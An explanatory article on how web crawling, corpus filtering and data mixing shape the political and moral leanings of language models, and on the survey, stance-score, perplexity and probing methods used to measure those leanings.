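# How Pretraining Data and Its Filtering Shape the Values of Language Models

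## Pretraining, base models and how their values are measured

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers make one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the public web. The result is called the base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

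A web corpus contains sermons, party manifestos, state news reports and many forum posts, and a model that learns to predict this text picks up regularities in what people write about contested matters. This raises three questions: which political, religious and moral leanings a model has by the end of pretraining, how the filters used to build the corpus change those leanings, and how much of them remains after post-training. "Values" here means the consistent tendencies a model shows when it completes or answers questions on such matters, and implies nothing about inner experience. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) refers to values "manifested in" models for the same reason.

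Most survey research on this subject has tested finished assistants, as Lerner and Yvon (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*. Base models are harder to test, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what a given test can show about them.

### From web crawl to base model

The pieces that a model predicts are tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For a text of L tokens, the model's probability is a product of L factors, each conditional on everything before it:

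P(t₁ … t_L) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t_L | t₁ … t_L₋₁)

During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, which is the sum over the corpus of −log₂ of the probability the model gave each token. A token given a probability of one half adds one bit to the loss, and a token given 1/1,024 adds ten. No term in the loss measures truth, fairness or approval. The model improves on both a pamphlet and the rebuttal to it by learning how each kind of writing continues.

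Pretraining text usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's ongoing archive of web pages. Corpus builders strip out the page code, keep the languages they want and delete duplicates. They then filter the remaining text. A blocklist removes text that contains listed words or comes from listed sites. A toxicity filter, which may be a blocklist or a trained classifier, removes text that it flags as hateful, abusive or sexual. A quality filter keeps text that resembles some chosen model of good writing. Finally, the builders mix the sources, deciding what share each one gets. They may upsample some text, giving it a larger share of the training data than it would naturally have.

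The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for its Olmo 3 models along with the models themselves, so every stage of their training can be examined. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, made from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stretch of next-token training, used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the models to handle long documents. Post-training had three steps: supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example dialogues, preference training raises the probability of a chosen answer over a rejected one, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers, often ones that a program can check. For the larger model, with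 32 billion parameters, everything up to the base model took about 47 days, while post-training, the stage that deliberately shapes conduct, took about nine. Its shorter duration does not indicate how strong its effect is.

Midtraining makes pretraining and post-training harder to separate. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and applies it to any phase between the two, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix for Olmo 3 Base to prepare the model for post-training. Strictly, a base model has had no training to follow instructions, but Olmo 3 Base has had a little, so a test of it may pick up some of an assistant's manner.

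Six open corpora recur in the research:

- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the earliest of them. Google researchers made it from Common Crawl to train a model called T5.
- The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, combines web text with books, academic papers, code and other collections. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on it.
- RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, consists of filtered web pages and supplied text for the Falcon models.
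- Dolma is the Allen Institute's corpus for the Olmo models, now in its third version.
- FineWeb is a filtered version of Common Crawl from the company Hugging Face, which also publishes a subset of educational pages.
- DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, began as a contest between filtering methods on a common pool of web text, and its baseline corpus went into several open models.

These six samples of the web are not independent. Dolma, for example, contains portions of DCLM and FineWeb. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the training data of open models and found so much overlap that they restricted their study to Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three families whose corpora do not overlap. Two models whose corpora draw on the same source may lean the same way for that reason alone.

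An auditor can draw a random sample of documents from an open corpus and count what it contains, but nobody outside the companies can do that for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and Kapoor, 2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, does not show what the model was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 downloadable releases against 24 points about pretraining. Releases that offered the weights and little else met 5.19 points on average, and releases that also opened their data and code met 16.07, though some of that gap arises because access to data helped to decide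 both the grouping and the score. Only three of the 41 gave an adequate breakdown of the corpus by subject domain, and only two by language. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the sources of its training data and their shares, but Meta's later Llama reports contain nothing equivalent. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often choose Llama 3.1, even though they cannot look up the text it learned from.

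### How text becomes a tendency

A corpus has no single author, and its documents contradict one another. Individual documents mostly do not contradict themselves, because one person with one set of opinions wrote each of them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that this difference drives a good deal of what a language model learns. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to work out from the part it has what kind of writer produced it. A base model's answer is then roughly a weighted sum over kinds of writer:

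P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(writer k | prompt) × P(answer | writer k, prompt)

The first factor is the weight of each kind of writer given the prompt, which depends on how much such writers contributed to the corpus and how well the prompt's wording and format match their text. The second factor is how writers of that kind would continue the prompt.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the relevant text comes from writers who agree with some proposition nine times in ten, and 40 per cent from writers who agree one time in ten. On a prompt that fits both groups equally well, the model's probability of agreeing is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. If the prompt's style instead puts 90 per cent of the weight on the first group, the same model's probability of agreeing with the same proposition rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If the style puts 90 per cent of the weight on the second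 group, the probability falls to 18 per cent.

The same calculation shows how a filter's effect depends on the prompt. If a filter deletes half of the second group's text, regardless of the opinions expressed, the first group's share rises from 60 to 75 per cent, and agreement on the neutral prompt rises from 58 to 70 per cent. On the prompt in the first group's style, agreement rises only from 82 to about 86 per cent, because text in that style already came mostly from the first group. A test that uses prompts in a distinctive style can therefore miss most of a filter's effect. A prompt in the second group's style will still bring out that group's opinions, but somewhat less often.

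Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent were consistent with the first kind of author, 33 per cent with the second, and 36 per cent only with the third, which is close to the mixture in the training text. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first kind of author, 89 per cent of the propositions that followed came from the first set.

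The same pattern appears in real text, which is messier. Andreas describes an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network learned to track whether a review was favourable, with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the generated reviews strongly positive or negative. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) extends the argument from single writers to groups of similar writers. The BBC and the *New York Times* share beliefs and a writing style, so evidence that a text comes from one leads a model to give more weight to text like the other's.

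The clearest political examples come from *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), which prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings. The model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in that conservative think tank's own voice, and continued the matching opening about the American Civil Liberties Union with "we". Seen alone, the first completion would make the model look progressive and the second would make it look conservative, but each reflects the kind of writer that its opening suggests.

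The formula is an approximation. The analyst divides the corpus into kinds of writer, and the model does not store a list of them. Some of the corpus is machine-generated text with no author who holds opinions. Andreas also grants that real models infer their authors less cleanly than his toy model did. Even so, a base model has a distribution of views that depends on the prompt, and if it was trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have one belief. Any claim about its values therefore needs to include the prompts used to measure them.

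### Free completion and answer probabilities

Tam's sentence openings are an example of free completion, the test closest to what a base model normally does. The researcher supplies an opening, the model continues it, and people or a classifier judge the result. The judging can be reliable. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label free-text answers from two chat models as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 99 per cent of cases for one model and all cases for the other, although the prompts had asked for a clear stance. The openings are a bigger problem, because each one sets the writer weights before the model has produced a word, and there is no neutral set of openings to sample from. Free completion can therefore show only what share of continuations took a given side after particular openings. That result becomes reasonably general if researchers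 use many openings on one issue, in several registers, and sample many continuations of each.

A method that requires less computation gives the model multiple-choice survey questions and uses its next-token probabilities. The prompt contains the question, the options labeled A, B, C and so on, and "Answer:". The researcher takes only the probabilities of the label tokens and rescales them to sum to one. This gives a distribution over answers that researchers can compare with the distribution from a human survey.

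Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models, most of them base models, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire that covers topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. They asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in thousands of orders when there were too many to try them all, and measured how far the average probability of the label "A" departed from 1/k, where k is the number of options. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. If a model gives "A" a probability of 70 per cent on a two-option question regardless of which option it labels, the model seems to agree 70 per cent of the time when "agree" comes first and 30 per cent when "disagree" does. The average over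 both orders is 50 per cent, which reflects no opinion.

In practice, once the researchers averaged over the order of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to uniform, even on questions where the population's answers are lopsided, such as whether the respondent gave birth in the past year. They also found that a model seems to best represent whichever group's answers are closest to an even split. They confirmed this on the opinion surveys from earlier studies, which undercuts earlier claims that particular groups' views were better represented in the training data.

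Another weakness is that previous work treated survey answers as independent and ignored the correlations between questions, as *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) observes. For example, people who oppose one kind of public spending tend to oppose others. A base model that imitates a mixture of writers, asked each question separately, could match the average answer to every question without its combined answers resembling those of any real respondent.

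One remedy is to teach the model the answer format. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, begin every training sequence with supervised fine-tuning because the model must learn to give an option number before they can evaluate it. This works, but the model they then measure is no longer a base model. Answer probabilities are still useful for comparing two base models that differ only in their training data. A bias towards "A" that both models share will roughly cancel, and a shift that holds across all orders of the answer options is evidence about the data, even if neither model's probabilities mean much on their own.

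### Agree/disagree batteries and the stance score

The best-known tests of a model's values are lists of statements to agree or disagree with. The popular online Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. It converts the answers into a position on two scales, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

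Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given this test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. They then varied the procedure on up to ten chat models. Without such prompts, every model gave many answers that the test cannot score, and three versions of GPT and one open model gave no valid answers. Small changes in wording shifted the results considerably. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt asked it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and the open model Mistral 7B on 14. Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

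They tested no base models, but there is little reason to expect base models to do better. In an earlier study they review, GPT-2, a base model, was the least stable model under paraphrase. According to Lerner and Yvon, Labat and colleagues found that base models' answers varied so much with phrasing that surveys could not assess the models' leanings.

Ceron and colleagues designed their stance score to average out this instability. A stance is support for or opposition to a stated policy.

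1. They take 239 statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. Annotators have linked each statement to one or more of eight policy issues, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration policy. Agreement with free childcare for at least three days a week, for instance, counts as support for an expanded welfare state.
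2. Each statement comes in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the meaning inverted. They combine these with 12 different instructions, which gives 72 wordings.
3. They sample 30 answers to each wording, with the model's randomness setting at 1 so that the answers can differ. That makes 2,160 answers per statement and about 516,000 per model.
4. For policy p and model m they compute

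Stance(p, m) = (1 / |Jₚ|) × Σⱼ a(p, j) × r(m, j)

Here Jₚ is the set of statements that are relevant to the policy and that the model answered, a(p, j) is +1 if agreeing with statement j favours the policy and −1 if it opposes the policy, and r(m, j) is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1.

If r is an average over answers, the model from the worked example scores 0.16 on that statement at 58 per cent agreement and 0.64 at 82 per cent. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model took the same position almost regardless of wording. A score near zero may mean that the corpus contains two opposing views of equal weight, or that the model failed to follow the question and answered at random. The negated and inverted versions only partly correct for a model that agrees with everything. In a plain average over the six versions, such a model would still score one third on a statement, because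 agreement counts towards the same position in four of the six.

The second reading of zero is plausible for base models. Ceron and colleagues report weak signals from them even when prompts are written as text to continue, and Pythia gave so many unusable answers that its scores showed no statistically significant relationship to its corpus. I would therefore trust the sign of a base model's score on an issue when the score is clearly different from zero, but read very little into its size, even when comparing it with an assistant's.

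The sign of a base model's score is therefore somewhat reliable when the score is clearly different from zero, but its size is much less reliable, especially when compared with an assistant model's score.

Tam objects that a battery leaves no room for a balanced answer, a problem that averaging does not fix. A model that must agree or disagree with a statement about regulating corporations cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides, so its forced answers may match progressive positions even if it has no general leaning. On this view, the left lean that many studies report could be a product of the format. Some evidence supports her. When Röttger and colleagues replaced the options with free text, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, never the other way, and about two thirds of the changes on the economic scale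 went to the right. But Lerner and Yvon cite a later study by Röttger's group in which the texts that assistants wrote on debated issues aligned closely with the positions of US Democrats. The format therefore seems to explain only part of the lean in assistants.

The complaint applies less to tests of base models. Hedging occurs mostly in assistant models, and the base-model completions that Tam prints on political topics take a side without being forced to. A more serious worry with base models is that their choice of option may have nothing to do with the question.

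Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to particular uses and wordings, and to test how well those claims hold when the questions are reworded. A single pair of coordinates on a political compass cannot support much, but a test that uses many wordings can support a claim such as "this model favours stricter environmental rules across these 72 ways of asking".

### Perplexity and linear probes

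Two further methods ask the model no questions. Lerner and Yvon use the training loss itself. They take manifestos and parliamentary speeches, compute how many bits the model needs for each party's texts, and compare. The usual summary is perplexity:

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t))

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers have used such measures to compare how well models predict texts from different political parties. Because the length of a text affects these figures, they matched the parties' texts for length, and they avoided comparing raw perplexity between models that divide text into tokens differently. In Portuguese manifestos, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B needed an average of 152 bits to encode a text from the far-right party Chega and 128 for one from the centre-left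 Socialist Party. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts from far-right and nationalist parties were generally harder to predict than those of social democrats.

Measuring perplexity doesn't require a base model to follow instructions, which is an advantage over surveys. But perplexity measures how familiar a text is to the model. A party's texts may take more bits to encode because the corpus holds few like them, or because the party writes in a less predictable way, and neither implies that the model would argue against the party. In the terms of the writer formula, perplexity is evidence of how well the model has learned a kind of writer, but not of which kind an ordinary question will elicit.

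Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from them. Tam used a probe trained to tell Republican from Democratic authors in 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the post-trained version, the probe would rank a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93 or 94% of the time. The probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and a new text's position along that direction is its partisan score. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that probes detect political concepts well from the middle layers onward.

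High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about party, but not that the model uses this information when it writes, or that the probe has found party rather than something correlated with it. In Tam's results, for example, the Instruct model's balanced answers scored on the Republican side of zero. She traced about two thirds of that offset to a constant that came from the average congressional tweet. She also found that most of the contribution from the model's own features came from one that responds to formal, numbered prose, a format that Republicans happened to use more often in those tweets. Probes also do not transfer freely between models. Tam trained hers on the Instruct version and cautions that the base model's scores along the same direction carry no partisan meaning by themselves, which limits what her comparison of the two versions can establish about the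 base model.

Intervening on a model's activations helps show whether the model uses the representation a probe finds. When Tam pushed the base model's activations along a direction associated with attacks on Joe Biden, its completion mocked federal diversity programmes. A direction associated with progressive advocacy made it call them a moral imperative. A probe combined with such a test supports the claim that the model represents partisanship along the probed direction and that changing this representation changes the text. Other methods are needed to determine which side the model takes by default.

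### Correlation and data ablation

Even a perfect measure of a model's leanings would not show that pretraining text caused them. The evidence on that comes in two kinds.

An audit measures the corpus and the model and compares the two. Ceron and colleagues did this with their stance score and a matching score for documents. They found a strong correlation, but say it does not establish that changing the data would change the model. They have reason to be cautious, because the correlation for each model rests on only eight points, one per policy issue. The corpora they compared are also so similar in political direction that a model would probably correlate about as well with a corpus it had never seen as with its own. And web text that leans one way on migration may differ in many other respects from text that leans the other way, and any of these might be what influences the model. Audits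 are still the only way to learn what real corpora contain, and they can cover trillions of tokens by sampling.

In a data ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models with one kind of data added, removed or reweighted, and attribute the difference in the models' behaviour to the difference in the data. Because this is an experiment, it can support a causal claim, but it is expensive at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million at market rates, and an ablation at that scale would require running the base-model part of that training at least twice. Researchers therefore train much smaller models, or they use continued pretraining, which gives an existing base model further next-token training on a chosen body of text. Continued pretraining is affordable, but the model sees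 the chosen text last and in concentrated form, whereas in an ordinary corpus the same text would be scattered among everything else, so the measured effect may be larger than the text would normally have. Ablations on small models can instead miss real effects. Ettinger and colleagues note that their small models sometimes performed at chance, with differences too slight to tell from noise, so when such an ablation finds no effect, the model may have been too weak to show one.

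## Which parts of the web a corpus collects

A crawler chooses which pages to fetch before any filter runs. The corpus builder then chooses how often the model trains on each source, and some site owners refuse to supply text. In the writer formula, these choices set how much each kind of writer contributes. Almost all the evidence on them comes from documentation, audits and a few simulated crawls, so it describes the text and is only indirect evidence about the models.

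### How Common Crawl picks its pages

The fullest account of the selection is by Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, who interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer in 2023. For years the project relied on lists of addresses that other companies donated. Since 2017 it has ranked sites almost automatically, by a measure called harmonic centrality:

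H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links it takes to get from y to x. If 100 sites link directly to a newspaper and another 1,000 reach it in two steps, those sites add 100 + 500 = 600 to its score. A village history society that five sites link to directly and another 40 reach in two steps gets 5 + 20 = 25 from those sites.

A site with a high score is more likely to be crawled, and the crawler takes more of its pages. Each page starts with its site's score, and the page's score rises if it is new or the crawler has not visited it for a while. The crawler works down the ranking until it fills a monthly quota. In August 2023 the database held 25 billion addresses, and the director said the crawler stopped at about three billion. He thought a crawl ten times larger would mostly add junk.

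The ranking favours sites that other sites link to, in practice established institutions and Wikipedia, regardless of what their pages contain. Baack warns that this makes text from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. However, the largest sites are less dominant than expected from their scores. Facebook and other big social platforms have long blocked the crawler, and Common Crawl cautions that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because the crawler obeys sites' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers. Even for Wikipedia, the crawl includes only a sample of articles.

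Little of this has changed since Baack's interviews. Common Crawl still says it prioritises pages by harmonic centrality, though it now also uses PageRank, Google's well-known link measure. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, an average of about 65 per domain. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so Common Crawl had visited about two thirds of the pages before.

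In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, tested the ranking by simulating crawls that could fetch only 10 per cent of the available pages. Crawls that took sites in order of centrality reached roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .de or .br) as crawls that took them in random order. They also did not reliably collect more pages that developers' quality classifiers would rate highly. Depending on the classifier, they collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many as the random-order crawls.

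Ostendorff proposes instead to fetch three pages from each site, score them with a quality classifier and then crawl the best-scoring sites in full. At small budgets this yielded up to 7.8 times as many highly rated pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. But the classifier would then help determine which pages the archive contains. Common Crawl currently removes almost nothing except spam, so a developer who dislikes one filter can apply another to the same pages, which would be impossible for pages the crawler never fetched.

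### Languages, countries and the case of C4

English dominates the crawl partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version by default. Baack writes that most of the content is English, but the encyclopedia article *Common Crawl* puts English at 46 per cent of documents in March 2023.

Domain endings roughly indicate where pages come from. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, European endings account for 29.7 per cent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9, South American ones for 3.0 and African ones for 0.6. Another 45 per cent of pages end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere. The shares also vary from year to year. British sites fell from 2.4 per cent of pages in 2021 to 0.8 in 2023 and rose back to 2.1 in 2024, and Brazilian and Australian sites dipped at the same time. A corpus built only from the 2023 crawls would contain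 unusually little from these three countries.

Common Crawl has been trying to widen its coverage. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported that 67 volunteers had helped add more than 4,700 non-English addresses to the list the crawler starts from. That is few compared with the billions of pages in the crawl, but each address can lead the crawler to many more. Corpora that keep only the English part of their web text, such as Dolma 3, will not benefit from these additions.

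C4 is a cleaned version of a single web crawl from April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that Google's patent archive supplied more of its text than any other site, followed by Wikipedia. American and British newspapers were also near the top, and US military sites supplied a surprising amount. About 51 per cent of the pages sampled were hosted in the United States. India, which has many millions of English speakers, had only about 3.4 per cent as many pages as the US. Server location is a crude guide to authorship, since a blogger in Lagos may well use an American host, but this practice is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

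In 2023 the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute ranked the roughly 15 million sites in C4. The top three were a patent site, Wikipedia and the document-sharing site Scribd, and five of the top ten were news outlets. Business sites were the largest category, ahead of technology and news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) notes that the analysis also found white supremacist, propaganda and conspiracy sites.

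These rankings are by token count, which is a weak guide to a site's influence on a model's values. Patents contain almost nothing about abortion or immigration, so their writers have very little influence on how a model responds to prompts about either subject. A few hundred opinionated sites much further down the list could easily have more influence.

### Reddit's voters and repeated passes

Developers rarely use web text in the proportions in which they find it. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). People with no connection to Reddit wrote most of the text, but Reddit's users determined which pages the corpus included. The low threshold removes links that everyone ignored or disliked, but the selection depends mainly on what Reddit users think is worth posting.

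Baack objects that these users are a largely homogeneous group that includes many members of toxic communities, and that some of the links those members liked were probably included. The users' choices affected the Pile in two ways. The Pile includes OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText that runs to April 2020, and its builders also used OpenWebText2 as the model of good writing when they trained the classifier that selected pages from Common Crawl.

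The other way to give a source more weight is to repeat it. If source i has nᵢ tokens and the model passes over it rᵢ times, its share of training is

shareᵢ = rᵢnᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼnⱼ

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports the figures for GPT-3. Common Crawl supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected, or 82 per cent, but made up only 60 per cent of the training data. An enlarged WebText supplied 19 billion tokens, or 4 per cent of the collection, but made up 22 per cent of the training data. Wikipedia's share rose from 0.6 per cent to 3 per cent. GPT-3 was trained on the WebText and Wikipedia text about three times each, but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. A token from a page that had passed the Reddit test therefore counted about eight times as much as one from Common Crawl. The common statement that more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's tokens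 came from Common Crawl is true only of the tokens collected, not of those used in training.

Books got a smaller boost. GPT-3's two book collections made up 13 per cent of the tokens in the dataset and 16 per cent of those used in training, although training made about two passes over the smaller collection. The Pile also included Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a heavy technical slant, as a separate component. It made up about 5 per cent of the mixture, with two passes over it.

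### The mixture in Dolma 3

Ettinger and colleagues give the size of every source in the Dolma 3 pool and in the mix they drew from it. The last column below gives each source's size in the mix divided by its size in the pool. This ratio is an average over the whole source, including text they dropped.

| Source | Pool, billion tokens | Mix, billion tokens | Share of pool | Share of mix | Average passes |
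|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The model read the mathematical pages about 4.5 times, but their share rose sevenfold from the pool to the mix. This is because the mix is only 64 per cent of the size of the pool (4.5 / 0.64 ≈ 7), mostly because the developers discarded so much web text. For the same reason, the share of a source that the model reads exactly once still rises by more than half.

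Wikipedia's share of training has fallen from 3 per cent for GPT-3 to 0.04 per cent, while the share of academic writing has grown. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a collection of academic papers supplied 58.6 billion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the previous Olmo generation's mix, or 1.5 per cent. Academic PDFs make up 13.6 per cent of Dolma 3. If researchers' opinions differ from those of the wider public, this increase is probably the change in the table most likely to affect a model's views. Code and mathematics gained more in relative terms, but they contain few opinions on contested matters, so adding them leaves the balance among political writers about the same.

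Dolma 3's pretraining mix has no separate entry for Stack Exchange or Reddit. In midtraining, 5.9 per cent of the tokens are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from posts and comments in academically relevant Reddit forums. These questions keep the information in the posts but presumably lose the users' way of arguing. Another 3 per cent of midtraining is questions and answers that a model generated from Wikipedia passages, so Wikipedia has more influence than its share of pretraining suggests.

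Most of the weighting that could affect values happens within the web text. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 crawls from Common Crawl, which returns to the same well-linked sites month after month. Those sites would have counted many times over if duplicates had been kept. After the first filters, removing exact copies cut the number of documents by 67 per cent. A classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, and a second classifier ranked those within each topic by quality.

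To set the topic shares, the developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures. They measured how well each model predicted the right answers to benchmark questions, giving priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, and calculated which mixture should do best. That mixture greatly increased the share of science and software. This first round used the web text of DCLM, for which *Olmix* (2026) reports 427 billion tokens of science, mathematics and technology, 442 billion of entertainment and 278 billion of religion. The procedure did not measure political or religious leanings, so the final share of political and religious text is a by-product of what helps models answer benchmark questions.

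Quality ranking then changes the weights within each topic. In the developers' illustration, the bottom 40 per cent of documents are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. One person's article about an election can therefore appear seven times while another person's article about the same election is left out, depending on how the classifier scores their prose. The classifier's examples of good text include answers from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five forum, so Reddit influences this ranking too.

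### Sites that bar AI crawlers

A site can use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may fetch which of its pages. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier tests cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed these files.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), an audit of 14,000 sites, was the first study to document the scale of the refusals. It found that robots.txt files fully blocked crawlers from about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, and from 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Counting restrictions in sites' terms of service, which crawlers do not read, raised the figure for the whole corpus to 45 per cent.

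Refusals have since spread. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites barred OpenAI's training crawler in their robots.txt files, and 9.5 per cent barred Common Crawl's. A quarter of the top thousand barred OpenAI's. News outlets refuse more often than most sites, but the rate depends heavily on the kind of outlet. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

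Whether left and right block at different rates depends on how one measures leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did it in two ways:

| Measure of leaning | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the outlet by Media Bias/Fact Check (3,668 news outlets) | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Party of the US Twitter users who share the site (15,200 sites of all kinds) | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

The percentages are the share of sites that block OpenAI's training crawler. On both measures, centrist sites block it far more often than sites on either side. Left and right differ only under the outlet ratings, and I would be cautious about attributing that gap to politics, because factual reliability makes a similar difference. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent block the crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. If right-leaning outlets on the list more often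 have low factual ratings, the gap could largely reflect the kind of publisher rather than its politics. The misinformation study takes its labels from the same rating organisation, so it isn't an independent check.

The training data shows the same pattern more faintly. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare the years before and after 2023 and report much larger increases, of 54.6 per cent for the left and 43.5 per cent for the right. Both comparisons show an increase, but its size is uncertain. They do not claim that blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may just have published more.

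Refusals have less effect on any particular model because old crawls remain available and some publishers have sold access. More than 20 per cent of the text that FineWeb's educational subset took from crawls before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl is now barred from collecting. A corpus like Dolma 3, which pools crawls up to the end of 2024, still has much of what the newest crawls lack. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, so the news in a commercial model's corpus may differ from the news in any corpus that outsiders can audit.

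None of these audits measured an effect on a model's values, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave political neutrality to future research. The nearest experimental result comes from a 2025 paper, cited by Common Crawl, which found that respecting opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge in models. The opinions a model expresses could still change without such a loss.

A rough calculation suggests that the shift between left and right would be small. By the outlet ratings, strongly partisan right-wing text grew from 19.3 to 24.8 per cent of the FineWeb text that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified, and strongly partisan left-wing text grew from 18.9 to 22.4 per cent. The right's share of this partisan text rose from 50.5 to 52.5 per cent. If nine in ten right-wing writers and one in ten left-wing writers agree with some proposition, a model that imitates only these two groups would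 become 1.6 percentage points more likely to agree, far less than the effect of rewording a question. Losing centrist text might matter more, because models would have fewer examples of neutral reporting to imitate, but that is a guess until someone trains models with and without the sites that have opted out.

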